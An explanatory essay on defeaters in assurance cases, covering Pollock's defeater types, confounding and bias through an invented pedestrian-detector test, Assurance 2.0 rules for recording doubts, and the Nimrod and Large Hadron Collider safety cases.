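# Defeaters in Assurance Cases: Confounding Variables and Biased Data

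## Assurance cases, defeaters, confounders and bias

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated critical property, such as security or reliability. The system might be an aircraft, a drug pump or a piece of software. When the property is safety, engineers call the document a safety case. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) divides the readers of an assurance case into developers, who must satisfy themselves that the system is safe, and evaluators, who must decide, without redoing the developers' work, whether it may go into service. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012), a report from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University, likens the document to a legal case, in which fingerprints and witnesses are the evidence and the attorneys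 argue why a jury should take them as proof of guilt.

A defeater is a specific, recorded reason to doubt some part of an assurance case. Engineers often have trouble finding defeaters systematically because, as *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) notes, the cases frequently contain unwritten assumptions. Many of these assumptions are about data, for example that the sample was representative, that the instruments were accurate, or that the two groups in a comparison differed only in the thing under study. Confounding and bias are the two broadest statistical terms for the ways such assumptions fail.

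### Claim, argument and evidence

In an invented example, a carmaker's engineers want to show that their new pedestrian detector is safer than the old one. The detector is software that finds people in camera images so that the car can brake. On a test track where dummies cross in front of the car, the new detector misses 30 dummies in 1,000 trials (3%) and the old one misses 91 in 1,000 (9.1%).

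The claim is the statement to be believed, here that the new detector is safer than the old one. The evidence is the supporting observations, in this case the two counts of missed dummies. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. It is roughly that a detector which misses fewer dummies on the track will miss fewer people on the road, and that a car which misses fewer people is safer.

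Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, distinguish two kinds of claim at the bottom of this structure. A measured claim sits directly above the evidence and states what the evidence is ("the new detector missed 30 dummies in 1,000 trials"). A useful claim sits above that and states what the evidence means ("the new detector is less likely to miss a pedestrian"). The step from the measured claim to the useful one needs its own justification, and it can be a large step. In their earlier report, Bloomfield and Rushby give the percentage of objects that a vision system identifies under test as an example of a property far removed from the safety of an autonomous car. They also warn that it may be infeasible to work out after the fact why a system built with machine learning should have the properties its makers claim, since such systems lack the structure and design that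 could supply reasons. A learned pedestrian detector is such a system, so its assurance case has to rely heavily on test data.

### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

Track results support a conclusion about road safety but do not prove it. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible because further information can give us reason to drop the conclusion even if the premises are still true. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart introduced the word in 1948, and the epistemologist John L. Pollock later built a detailed theory around it.

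A rebutting defeater is a reason, not necessarily conclusive, to think a conclusion false. Pollock illustrates this in *Defeasible Reasoning* with someone who has seen a number of swans, all white, and so has a reason to think that all swans are white. If she then sees a black swan in Australia, she must give up that conclusion, even though her earlier observations were correct. The black swan is a rebutting defeater. If Herbert, an ornithologist, tells her that not all swans are white, his testimony is also a rebutting defeater, even though he might be mistaken or lying.

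Now Simon, whom she regards as very reliable, tells her not to believe Herbert because Herbert is incompetent. Simon's warning is an undercutting defeater because it removes her reason to infer the fact from Herbert's word. She still has no cause to doubt that Herbert said what he said, and she has learnt nothing about the colour of swans, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident. Pollock (1994) gives a shorter example in *Justification and Defeat*. If a thing looks red, that is a reason to think it is red. Learning that a red lamp is shining on it removes that reason, although the thing may still be red.

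Pollock's exact definition fits test data closely. Someone who believes Q because of P assumes that P would have been false if Q were false. Pollock calls any reason to reject that assumption an undercutting defeater. Loosely, it is a reason to think the evidence could have come out the same even if the claim were false.

Rebuttal is mutual, because a reason for a conclusion and a reason against it each count against the other. When two equally reliable friends disagree about whether it is raining, Pollock advises believing neither. Undercutting works in only one direction. Simon's remark weakens Herbert's testimony but is not weakened by it.

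### The undermining defeater

Goodenough and colleagues brought this scheme into assurance. They write an inference as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where E is the evidence, C is the claim, and each item after "unless" is a defeater. The formula ends in dots because nobody can list all the exceptions. They added undermining defeaters, which attack the evidence itself, to Pollock's two kinds. Bloomfield and Rushby credit this addition to Goodenough's group at the SEI, which credits the argumentation theorist Henry Prakken.

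Their worked example adapts one from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin: Harry was born in Bermuda, so Harry is a British citizen. If Harry has renounced his citizenship, the claim is false, so the renunciation is a rebutting defeater. If both his parents were foreigners not legally settled in Bermuda when he was born, birth there does not by itself make him British. This defeater only undercuts the argument, because he could still have acquired citizenship later by living in the United Kingdom. If Harry was born in London, the premise is false, which undermines the argument even though he may well be British.

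All three can strike the pedestrian detector:

- Rebutting: cars with the new detector go into a pilot fleet and hit more pedestrians than cars with the old one on the same streets at the same hours. That is a reason to think the claim false, whatever happened on the track.
- Undermining: the scoring program counted a detection as a success even when it came after the car had passed the dummy. The figure of 3% is then wrong. Goodenough and colleagues list this among the typical doubts about test results, along with results that belong to an earlier version of the system.
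- Undercutting: every dummy on the track was of adult height. The counts are correct, but they give little reason to expect that the detector will see a child.

Pollock would probably not have wanted the extra category, because he held that rebutting and undercutting defeaters suffice to describe all defeat. Those two could cover this case, since the 3% figure is itself a conclusion that someone drew from video and log files, and a fault in the scoring program undercuts that inference. The separate name is still useful to engineers, because with it they know to check the logs and instruments rather than the reasoning.

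### Where an unrepresentative test set belongs

The dummies of adult height raise a very common doubt, that the test cases do not resemble the cases the system will meet. Sources classify this doubt differently. Pollock (1986), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, uses a sample that was not chosen at random as his example of an undercutting defeater, because the sample no longer supports the generalisation but gives no reason to think it false. Goodenough (2015), in the slides *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, treats doubt about whether engineers selected the tests at random from the operational profile (the mix of conditions the system will meet in use) as undermining, but treats the possibility that the tests missed important conditions as undercutting. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) uses only Pollock's two kinds of defeater and puts all inadequate evidence under undercutting.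 *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also uses only those two kinds. *Defeater Cards* (2026) lists beliefs about representativeness among the underlying assumptions that an author should write down beside each defeater, so that reviewers can reopen the question if the context changes.

Most of this disagreement arises from how the evidence is worded. Suppose the measured claim reads "the new detector missed 3% of a random sample of the crossings it will meet on the road". If the sample is unrepresentative, that claim is false, and the defeater undermines it. If the claim instead reads "the new detector missed 30 of 1,000 dummies on the track in June", it stays true, and the unrepresentative sample undercuts the inference from it to the next claim. Either label is acceptable. The danger is that a review will check only whether each statement of evidence is accurate, and so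 miss the problem with the second version.

### Confounders

So far the detector's evidence consists of two totals. Suppose the carmaker now splits them by light.

| | New detector | Old detector |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 18 missed of 900 (2%) | 1 missed of 100 (1%) |
| Night | 12 missed of 100 (12%) | 90 missed of 900 (10%) |
| All trials | 30 missed of 1,000 (3%) | 91 missed of 1,000 (9.1%) |

The new detector missed a larger share by day and a larger share by night, and yet a much smaller share overall. There is no slip in the arithmetic. An overall rate is an average of the day and night rates, weighted by how many trials took place in each:

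- New: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3.0%
- Old: 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.1%

The new detector's average comes mostly from easy daytime trials, and the old one's comes mostly from hard night trials. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

Behind it, in this story, is a staffing arrangement. The day crew mostly drove the car with the new detector and the night crew mostly drove the car with the old one. So light influenced which detector a trial used, and light also influenced whether the detector missed the dummy:

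```
            light (day or night)
             /              \
            v                v
   detector version  --->  missed pedestrian
```

A confounder is a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, and so produces or hides an association between them. If the crews had split day and night evenly between the two cars, light would still cause misses but would no longer favour either detector. With half of each detector's trials by day and half by night, and the same day and night miss rates as before, the new detector would miss 7% overall and the old one 5.5%. A variable on the lower arrow is instead part of how the detector affects misses. If the new software misses people because it takes longer to process each image, a fair comparison should include the effect of that delay.

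Pollock's 1986 paper has a rule that covers a simpler version of this. If most things of kind G have property F, that is a reason to expect F of the next G. The reason fails when one learns that the thing is also of a narrower kind H, in which F is less common:

prob(F | G and H) < prob(F | G)

Pollock classes that inequality as an undercutting defeater. The new system detected 97% of all dummies, which is a reason to expect it to detect the next one. An engineer who learns that the next one will cross at night should lower the estimated chance of detection to 88%.

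The confounded comparison is also a case of undercutting. Even if every count in the table is right, the difference between 3% and 9.1% gives no good reason to prefer the new detector, because the crew schedule could have produced it. It is less clear whether the split figures also rebut the claim. The old detector's daytime rate of 1% is based on a single missed dummy. The new detector's night rate of 12% comes from only 100 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 20%. The split figures are therefore only weak evidence that the new detector is more dangerous.

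### Four kinds of bias

Confounding arises from how causes are arranged in the world or in the test plan, and it can survive perfect record-keeping. Bias, in the sense used here, is a systematic error from how people selected, measured, labelled or reported the data. (Usage varies, and many epidemiologists count confounding as a bias as well.)

| Error | What goes wrong | Example from the detector tests |
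|---|---|---|
| Confounding | A third variable influences both the supposed cause and the outcome | Light affects both which detector the crew uses and how many dummies it misses |
| Selection bias | The way cases enter the data favours some kinds over others | The crews cancel trials in heavy rain, when detectors miss most |
| Measurement bias | An instrument or procedure errs in a consistent direction | A slow clock stamps late detections as timely ones |
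| Labelling bias | Whoever supplies the correct answers errs in a consistent direction | Annotators overlook people half hidden behind parked cars, so a detector that misses them loses no marks |
| Reporting bias | Results reach the reader or not depending on what they show | The supplier runs five test campaigns and submits the best two |

How much a bias matters depends on the claim. If the slow clock makes both detectors look better equally, the carmaker may still be right about which is better, but a claim that the new one misses fewer than 5% of pedestrians could be quite wrong. A bias that affects only one detector distorts the comparison too.

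### Why a larger sample does not help

An estimate can be wrong by chance or wrong by a systematic amount, and sample size affects only the chance part. In the usual decomposition, the expected squared error of an average from n trials is

b² + σ²/n

where σ² is the variance of a single trial and b is the systematic error. As n grows, σ²/n shrinks towards zero. There is no n under b².

With 1,000 trials of each detector, the new one appears better by 6.1 percentage points, give or take about 2.1 (a 95% margin). If the carmaker ran 100,000 trials of each with the same crews on the same shifts, the expected gap would still be 6.1 points, but the margin would fall to about 0.2. The engineers would then be more confident that the new detector is better, even though the rates in the table make it 1.5 points worse on an even mix of day and night.

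Collecting more data in the same way does not remove the biases either. If the trials leave out rainy days, running a hundred times as many still provides no data on rain. The slow clock is slow on every run, and annotators who overlook half-hidden people will keep overlooking them. A supplier that submits only its best campaigns has more to choose from when it runs more of them. Collecting new data differently does help, for example by giving the night crew the new detector for 900 trials.

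## How a defeater is recorded, tested and closed

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 as a stricter way of building assurance cases. Work on a case stops when it reaches what they call indefeasible justification, which means the developers have answered all reasonable doubts so thoroughly that they are confident no credible doubt remains that could change the decision to deploy. Developers therefore need a way to keep track of doubts, and *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) provides one. It explains how to handle doubts once somebody has them, while separate work covers how to find them.

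### From a vague doubt to a recorded answer

An Assurance 2.0 case is a diagram with claims in ovals, the reasons for each step in boxes between them, and evidence at the bottom. Anyone with a concern about part of the diagram adds a red oval that points to it. The wording can be as loose as "I think there's something missing here". Bloomfield and colleagues call such an entry a doubt, meaning a defeater with no subcase, or argument of its own, beneath it.

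Someone must eventually either dismiss the doubt or turn it into a specific counter-claim and build a subcase to test whether that counter-claim is true. In the invented carmaker example, the new pedestrian detector missed 3% of dummies and the old one missed 9.1%. A reviewer who finds the gap suspiciously wide records a doubt about the step from those counts to the claim that the new detector is less likely to miss a pedestrian. After reading the crew rosters, she can make the counter-claim that the new detector ran mostly by day and that the light alone could have produced the gap. Her subcase would contain the rosters and the table of misses by day and night.

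If the subcase holds up, the defeater stands, and the carmaker has to change the case and perhaps the detector. It might rerun the trials with both crews driving both cars. After the repair, the red oval no longer applies, but the team can mark it as addressed and keep it as a comment. Such a comment can puzzle later readers because it describes a fault in an earlier version of the case. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore ask for a short account of the problem and its repair, or a rewritten subcase that shows why the doubt does not hold for the new version.

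The doubt may also prove unfounded. Suppose another reviewer suspects that the clock on the track ran slow, but the calibration records show that it kept time. The main case does not change, and the refuted defeater stays in the file so that anyone who later has the same doubt can see how it was answered.

A team cannot remove every doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system that tolerates two faults, with good evidence that two is enough for any expected mission. A third fault is still possible. The team may accept that residual doubt if it writes down how likely a third fault is, how bad it would be, and why the combination is tolerable.

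A remaining doubt can be accepted only after someone estimates the likelihood and harm of what might go wrong, and sometimes nobody can make that estimate. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to part of a sample safety case for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The top claim is that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Part of the argument relies on monitoring to catch new kinds of attack, because nobody can foresee them. Barrett and colleagues supposed that a doubt remained about whether the monitoring would notice such an attack within a day. To accept that doubt, someone would have to estimate the likelihood and harm of late detection for attacks that nobody has yet seen.

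### How one open doubt holds up a whole case

Every claim in an Assurance 2.0 case has one of three values: true, false or unsupported. A claim is unsupported when its argument is incomplete or under challenge. The values propagate upwards from the bottom of the diagram.

| At the bottom of the diagram | Value |
|---|---|
| A claim with nothing beneath it | Unsupported |
| An assumption with a recorded justification | True |
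| A defeater that the team has accepted, with reasons, as a residual doubt | False |
| A reference to a separate case | The value of that case's top claim, or unsupported if it has none |
| Evidence | The measured claim directly above is true if the evidence is present, otherwise unsupported |

The rule in the last row is lenient because it checks only that the evidence is there. A folder of test results is enough to make "the new detector missed 30 dummies in 1,000 trials" true. The rules also treat each step of reasoning as sound until somebody objects. The designers chose defeaters over asking reviewers to tick every step they approve because a defeater, unlike a missing tick, records what is wrong with a step.

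Higher up, a typical step has this form:

side-claim and subclaims ⇒ parent claim

The subclaims directly support the parent claim, and the side-claim is a condition that the step depends on, for instance that a list of hazards is complete. If the subclaims and side-claim are all true, the parent is true. Otherwise the parent is unsupported but not necessarily false, even when a subclaim is false. Concluding that it is false would be denying the antecedent, like inferring from "If the bulb is an LED, it will last for years" that a different sort of bulb will soon burn out. The step from a measured claim to a useful one is an exception, because evidence can contradict the claim it was meant to support, as when a test fails, and the useful claim is then false.

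If an ordinary defeater's claim is false, its target keeps the value it had. If the claim is true or unsupported, the target becomes unsupported, regardless of the evidence beneath it. The target's parent depends on it, so the parent becomes unsupported too, and so on up to the top claim. One open defeater therefore keeps the whole case open, even if it has no subcase.

The target looks the same whether somebody has confirmed the defeater or nobody has investigated it, so a reader has to check the defeater's own value. True means the main argument needs repair, while unsupported means the investigation is unfinished. The rules also treat a trivial objection the same as a fatal one, because they assume that any true defeater defeats its target. People have to judge whether it does.

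Bloomfield and colleagues call these ordinary defeaters exploratory. An exact defeater is the plain negation of the claim it points to, and that claim has no other active support. The claim therefore takes the opposite truth value to the defeater, although an unsupported defeater still leaves the claim unsupported. "The new detector ran mostly by day" could not be an exact defeater, because its truth would not settle which detector is safer. Software cannot easily recognise a negation in ordinary English, so the author has to declare a defeater exact. As of May 2024, the Assurance 2.0 software did not yet carry out the reasoning that involves false claims.

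### A light bulb with two levels of defeater

Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the rules with an electrician who has installed a new light and wants assurance that it works. In outline:

```
The light is OK
 |-- the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK      (all true)
 |-- side-claim: these are the only things to check
       <== exploratory defeater: they are not enough
             any one of:
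             |-- the bulb works now but wears out
             |     <== exact defeater: the bulb has a long life
             |           either of:
             |           |-- it is an LED                (evidence)
             |           |-- its label promises 10,000 hours
             |-- the switch works now but soon fails     (undeveloped)
             |-- the wiring works now but soon fails     (undeveloped)
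```

Without the defeaters, the three checks and the side-claim are all true, so the top claim is true. With them, the values work out as follows, from the bottom up:

1. The evidence shows that the bulb is an LED. Either kind of bulb will do, so "the bulb has a long life" is true.
2. That claim is an exact defeater, so its target, "the bulb works now but wears out", is false.
3. Nobody has developed the claims about the switch and the wiring, so both are unsupported. None of the three ways of failing later is true, and the exploratory defeater above them is unsupported.
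4. An unsupported defeater makes its target unsupported. The side-claim falls, and the top claim with it.

The electrician has answered the doubt about the bulb but still has no assurance that the light is OK, because "OK" should have covered the future too. The electrician fixes this by defining "OK" to mean that the light works now and should keep working for a stated time under a stated pattern of use. The case then splits into one branch for the present and one for the future. The material under the defeater moves into the second branch, where the electrician must show that all three parts will last. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that in practice an engineer would skip most of this, write "light could fail in the near future" under the defeater as an assumption, and revise the case at once.

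Suppose the electrician goes further than the example and shows that the switch and the wiring will last too, so that all three ways of failing later are false. Under the rules as written, the exploratory defeater is still only unsupported, because an ordinary step never passes a false value upwards. The list might be incomplete, and the light might fail in a fourth way. To refute the defeater outright, the electrician would have to set an exact defeater against it ("these checks are enough") and support that by showing that each part will last and that no other part matters.

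### Eliminative argumentation and its score

Eliminative argumentation makes the case for safety by listing the ways the system could be unsafe and ruling them out, whereas an Assurance 2.0 case normally builds up support for the claim that the system is safe. The eliminative approach goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that one could establish a scientific theory by refuting the reasons it might be false.

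In 2013 Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, tried it on the keypad of a medical device. The claim is that the markings on the keys are unambiguous. A design review found no ambiguities, and logs of use showed no user errors. Behind those two pieces of evidence they found six doubts:

| Doubt | Status |
|---|---|
| The review looked at a design that is not the current one | Eliminated |
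| The review process was deficient | Eliminated |
| The logs are inaccurate | Eliminated |
| There were too few trials to meet every confusing situation | Eliminated |
| The users were not typical | Open |
| The conditions of use were not typical | Open |

The result is written as 4|6 and read as "four out of six". The two doubts still open both concern selection bias. Even if the logs are accurate and the trials numerous, nurses who already knew the device might have produced a clean record that newcomers would not.

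The score gives the number of doubts eliminated out of the total identified. In their earlier report, Goodenough and colleagues explain that 2/4 must not be reduced to 1/2, because two open doubts would then look like one. A score of 0 out of n means that nobody has eliminated any doubt, not that the claim is false. The number of doubts still open matters more than the total.

The same report shows how much the score depends on the way someone divides up an argument. A small program has four blocks of code, and one test runs three of them without error. If the engineers list one possible error per block, the test scores 3/4. If they list one per path instead, it scores 1/2, because the program has two paths and the test covers one. Either way, one block remains untested. Ordinary probabilities give different figures. If each block has one chance in a thousand of containing the kind of error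 in question, the program is 99.6% likely to be free of it before any test and 99.9% likely after this one. Goodenough and colleagues think their score gives more insight into what the test achieved.

The score is useful for seeing what work remains. It is weak as a measure of confidence because, as they acknowledge, it counts every doubt equally, however likely it is. An atypical group of users could explain the entire clean keypad record, but that doubt lowers the score no more than an unlikely mix-up of design versions would.

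BlackBerry QNX used eliminative induction for the 2018 certification of its operating system, without needing a numerical measure of confidence. Its six earlier cases, from 2010 to 2016, had used Bayesian networks (probability models that link many uncertain statements) and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a common way of drawing assurance cases. The company thought the change made the case more honest because its writers could now doubt the structure of the argument as well as the evidence.

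Assurance 2.0 also allows eliminative arguments, in which the author points the exact defeater "the system is unsafe" at the claim "the system is safe" and tries to refute it. Bloomfield and colleagues generally prefer positive cases but value contrary arguments as a guard against confirmation bias. Every exploratory defeater should be closed before a case reaches its evaluators, and the software can hide the closed ones. Some in the field would rather not show them at all. A colleague of theirs says that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". Others want proof that the developers considered opposing views.

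GSN records challenges with its dialectic extension. A challenge is a special arrow that can point at a claim or at another arrow. A refuted claim or arrow gets a large X. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, who are comparing a rival with their own method, GSN has no third value for claims that are unsupported, and it does not formally separate exact defeaters from exploratory ones. GSN also leaves engineers to judge what a confirmed challenge low in the diagram means for the claims above it, and they will probably redraw that part of the argument anyway. They also choose whether to keep old challenges on display. Assurance 2.0's rules make it harder to overlook the effect of an open doubt, but they are more cumbersome.

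### What a confounder does to the evidence

A confounder does its damage at the step from "the new detector missed fewer dummies" to "the new detector is less likely to miss a pedestrian". Bloomfield and colleagues suggest testing that step with two questions. How probable would the evidence E be if the claim C were true? How probable would it be if C were false? One measure they recommend, which they credit to Good, is

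log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

The fraction inside the brackets is the likelihood ratio. When it is 1, the logarithm is zero and the evidence does not help reviewers decide. Reviewers may put numbers into the formula or think through the two questions without them.

Suppose a test result has probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false. The ratio is 19. A reviewer who thought the claim as likely as not before the test should now be 95% confident:

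0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.95

Then someone finds a confounder that would often produce the same result even if the claim were false. The second probability rises from 0.05 to 0.60, the ratio drops to about 1.6, and the reviewer's confidence should be only 61%:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 0.61

The test result is still correct and just as probable if the claim is true, but it is now more probable if the claim is false. This is a numerical example of Pollock's undercutting defeater. In the extreme case, both probabilities are 0.95, their ratio is 1, and the reviewer's confidence returns to its starting point of 50%. Undercutting alone cannot lower her confidence below 50%. She needs a rebutting defeater for that, meaning evidence that is more probable if the claim is false than if it is true.

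In Assurance 2.0, a logarithm close to zero leaves the useful claim unsupported. Bloomfield and colleagues set no numerical cut-off, but a ratio of 1.6 would be hard to call strong support. High final confidence can hide this weakness. Someone who was already 90% sure of the claim would be 93% sure after the confounded test, but would have had nearly all of that confidence before it. Barrett and colleagues, following Bloomfield and Rushby, therefore weigh evidence by comparing confidence before and after it.

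Most confounders are only possibilities at first. If the reviewer gives this one an even chance of being present, and its presence is independent of whether the claim is true, the second probability is the average of 0.05 and 0.60, or 0.325. Her confidence is then about 75%. She has good reason to investigate, because the result will raise her confidence to 95% if the confounder is absent or lower it to 61% if it is present.

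The same arithmetic helps with a question that Barrett and colleagues leave open, which is whether refuting a defeater should raise confidence or only restore it. The reviewer who had allowed for the confounder becomes more confident when it is refuted, going from 75% to 95%. A colleague who had never considered the confounder stays at 95%, but his confidence is now better justified.

Two independent results, each with a ratio of 19, give a combined ratio of 361. A rerun with the same crews on the same shifts is not independent of the first test, so its ratio given the first result is close to 1. A second result helps most when it would be surprising given the first result alone but unsurprising if the claim is also true. Swapping the crews would supply such evidence.

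### The dispute over numbers for confidence

A single test can have a number, and engineers have proposed many ways to calculate one for the whole case. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, by Graydon and Holloway (2016) of NASA's Langley Research Center, examined twelve of these techniques. It found counterexamples for nine, meaning cases in which the technique gave an implausible answer. Graydon and Holloway had no suitable worked example to build on for the other three. They mostly altered the proposers' own examples, so that nobody could accuse them of misusing a technique.

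One counterexample is a system with 21 hazards. When the evidence about all of them is good, the technique gives the safety claim a support rating of 0.801. Graydon and Holloway then replaced the evidence about one hazard with evidence that they rated 0.05 for sufficiency and 0.90 for insufficiency. Because the evidence about the other 20 hazards was still good, the overall rating fell only to 0.765, and the argument was still acceptable by the technique's standard. Next they merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into a single entry, without changing the system or the evidence, and the rating fell to 0.079.

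Using another technique, Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1%, and confidence that the system was safe fell from 90% to 86%. A third technique asks, among other things, whether there is information on the competence of the staff who keep the hazard log. Graydon and Holloway point out that the answer would be yes even if that information were a long record of incompetence.

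They object that the proposers offered little evidence beyond illustrative examples, not that the underlying probability theory is wrong. The exceptions were an experiment with 31 master's students, which was also used to choose the settings of the technique it tested, and an opinion survey of 21 safety experts. They conclude that nobody should yet rely on such figures when deciding whether to put a critical system into service.

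Bloomfield and Rushby require a case to be sound before anyone attaches probabilities to it. In a sound case, the evidence is weighty enough and each step of reasoning truly supports the next claim. This rule prevents an overall figure from masking bad evidence about one hazard. The bad evidence would leave the claim about that hazard unsupported or false, so the case would stay open and there would be no overall figure.

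The rule offers less protection when hazards are merged. Assurance 2.0's usual calculation adds up doubts, where doubt is 1 minus confidence. If there is 1% doubt about each of 21 hazards, the total is 21%. If nineteen of them are merged into one entry that is also given 1%, the total falls to 3%. A careful analyst would give the merged entry 19%, but the calculation does not require this. Perhaps for this sort of reason, the method's developers, Bloomfield and colleagues, make only limited use of the total. They use it to show where a case needs more work and to trade confidence against cost in less critical systems, but they judge the case itself by the test of soundness.

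Barrett and colleagues tried the calculation on their frontier AI example. One of its claims is that the developers could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. For illustration they gave three supporting claims confidences of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. They describe two ways to combine such figures. One multiplies them, which assumes that the claims are independent. The other subtracts the sum of the doubts from 1 and gives a lower limit. If every side-claim were certain, the first method would give 0.43 and the second 0.30. (Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but the lower limit holds without it. That matters when one confounder could affect several claims.)

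Their main finding is that 95% confidence in the conclusion of a fragment with just seven components requires about 99.3% confidence in each. By the same arithmetic, a case with a hundred components would need about 99.95% in each. They doubt that anyone could justify such figures for judgements about uncertain future events. To get the starting figures, they propose replacing a panel of human experts with a panel of language models, partly because others could reproduce the result. Graydon and Holloway had already noted that repeatability is not enough, since a method that always reports medium confidence is perfectly repeatable.

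Practitioners are also sceptical of quantitative methods. In interviews cited by Barrett and colleagues, 13 of 19 practitioners viewed these methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Barrett and colleagues think that working out the probabilities can improve a safety case, but they consider it an open question whether any practical method can provide the confidence needed for catastrophic risks. They suggest that several diverse arguments for the same claim might help. However, Goodenough and colleagues describe a model by Littlewood and Wright in which two arguments together can justify less confidence than one alone, because the second may cast doubt on something the first relied on.

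## How defeaters are found: the Nimrod aircraft and the Large Hadron Collider

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Helmand Province, Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Enemy fire was not involved. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, a board of inquiry thought the fuel had most probably escaped during air-to-air refuelling.

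Engineers compiled a safety case for the Nimrod in 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, examined it in *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent review for the British government, and called it "a lamentable job from start to finish".

### A safety case for an aircraft everyone thought safe

BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up the case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work took four years, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*.

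Most people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Risktec quotes Haddon-Cave's verdict that this assumption fatally undermined the work. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that he called the safety case an "archaeological" exercise. The engineers dug up old design data and other historical documents to demonstrate that the aircraft was safe. They did little fresh analysis and did not set out to find gaps.

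Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes and give it too much weight. Even an honest engineer who is sure that an aircraft is safe will tend to treat an unfinished hazard assessment as paperwork to tidy up later.

BAE Systems left much of the Nimrod case unfinished, with 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the executive summary reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The two groups overlap, so together they cover less than 70% of the hazards. Hazard H73, a catastrophic fire around the hot duct, was in both.

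The relevant hazard had therefore been recorded but not properly assessed. Under Assurance 2.0, an open defeater about H73 would have left the top claim unsupported. That might have helped, but people who already think an aircraft is safe can also put off resolving a defeater, or accept it as a residual doubt with little justification.

### What 30 years of flying could show

Thirty years of successful flying sounds like strong evidence, and for common faults it is. For a rare one, the likelihood ratio shows how weak it can be. Suppose, with an invented figure, that a design flaw gives the fleet a 2% chance of a fatal fire each year. The chance of 30 years without one is

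0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

If the flaw is absent, the chance of 30 years without a fire of that kind is 1. If it is present, the chance is 0.55, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Someone who started out 50% confident that the flaw was absent would end up only 65% confident.

The real record was even weaker evidence. According to Risktec, Haddon-Cave found that the loss depended on three design flaws, dating from 1969, 1979 and 1989. Flights before 1989 could not test the full combination, so only about 16 of the 30 years were relevant. With the same invented 2%, the ratio falls to about 1.4. Counting only fatal fires also leaves out earlier incidents in those years that Haddon-Cave thought should have served as a warning.

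### Trying to show that a system is unsafe

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who specialises in system safety, argued in 2011 that engineers who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. They can find some for almost any system, such as the fact that it has not yet had an accident. She thinks analysts should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, by starting from the harm and working out how the system could cause it. If they try hard and fail, that is some evidence that the system is safe.

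Defenders of assurance cases reply that defeaters make this search part of the case. Bloomfield and colleagues let any reader attach a defeater, one reason being that they accept that people who judge a positive argument are prone to confirmation bias. Haddon-Cave also wanted a change of outlook, and proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases".

The reply is only partly convincing. Defeaters give objections a place in the document, but Leveson's complaint is about what the engineers are trying to achieve. A team that wants its product approved can write down weak objections and refute them all. *Defeater Cards*, the 2026 proposal for documenting defeaters, warns that people could game audits in this way. The value of defeaters depends largely on who raises the doubts and whether that person gains anything by finding a serious one.

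Graydon and Lehman (2025), of NASA's Langley Research Center, raise a second difficulty in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*. Published "defeaters" are sometimes ordinary failure conditions, such as a loss of power. System safety analysis, the established practice of listing hazards and tracing their causes, should already find these. Graydon and Lehman ask whether the search for defeaters adds to that analysis or replaces it, and at what cost. The search most clearly adds scrutiny of the evidence. A hazard analysis may list "the detector misses a pedestrian at night" without anyone asking whether the night trials support the miss rate in the safety case.

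### The protection system of the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider, at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, accelerates particle beams that carry enough energy to damage the machine if they become unstable. Its machine protection system is designed to prevent such damage, partly by dumping the beam. In 2023 Laure Millet and colleagues published an assurance case for the system, written as an eliminative argument.

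The case has 506 nodes (boxes in the diagram), according to *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026). In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) extracted 61 claims from the case and the 103 defeaters that the analysts had attached to them, an average of 1.7 defeaters per claim.

One of these defeaters concerns the 10 MHz signal that controllers monitor in two loops. If either loop loses the signal, the controllers withdraw permission for the beam and trigger a dump. The claim is that they will withdraw permission only in that event. The analysts asked whether 10 MHz was the right signal to monitor. If another signal of similar frequency got into the loop, the controllers might detect that one instead and leave the beam running.

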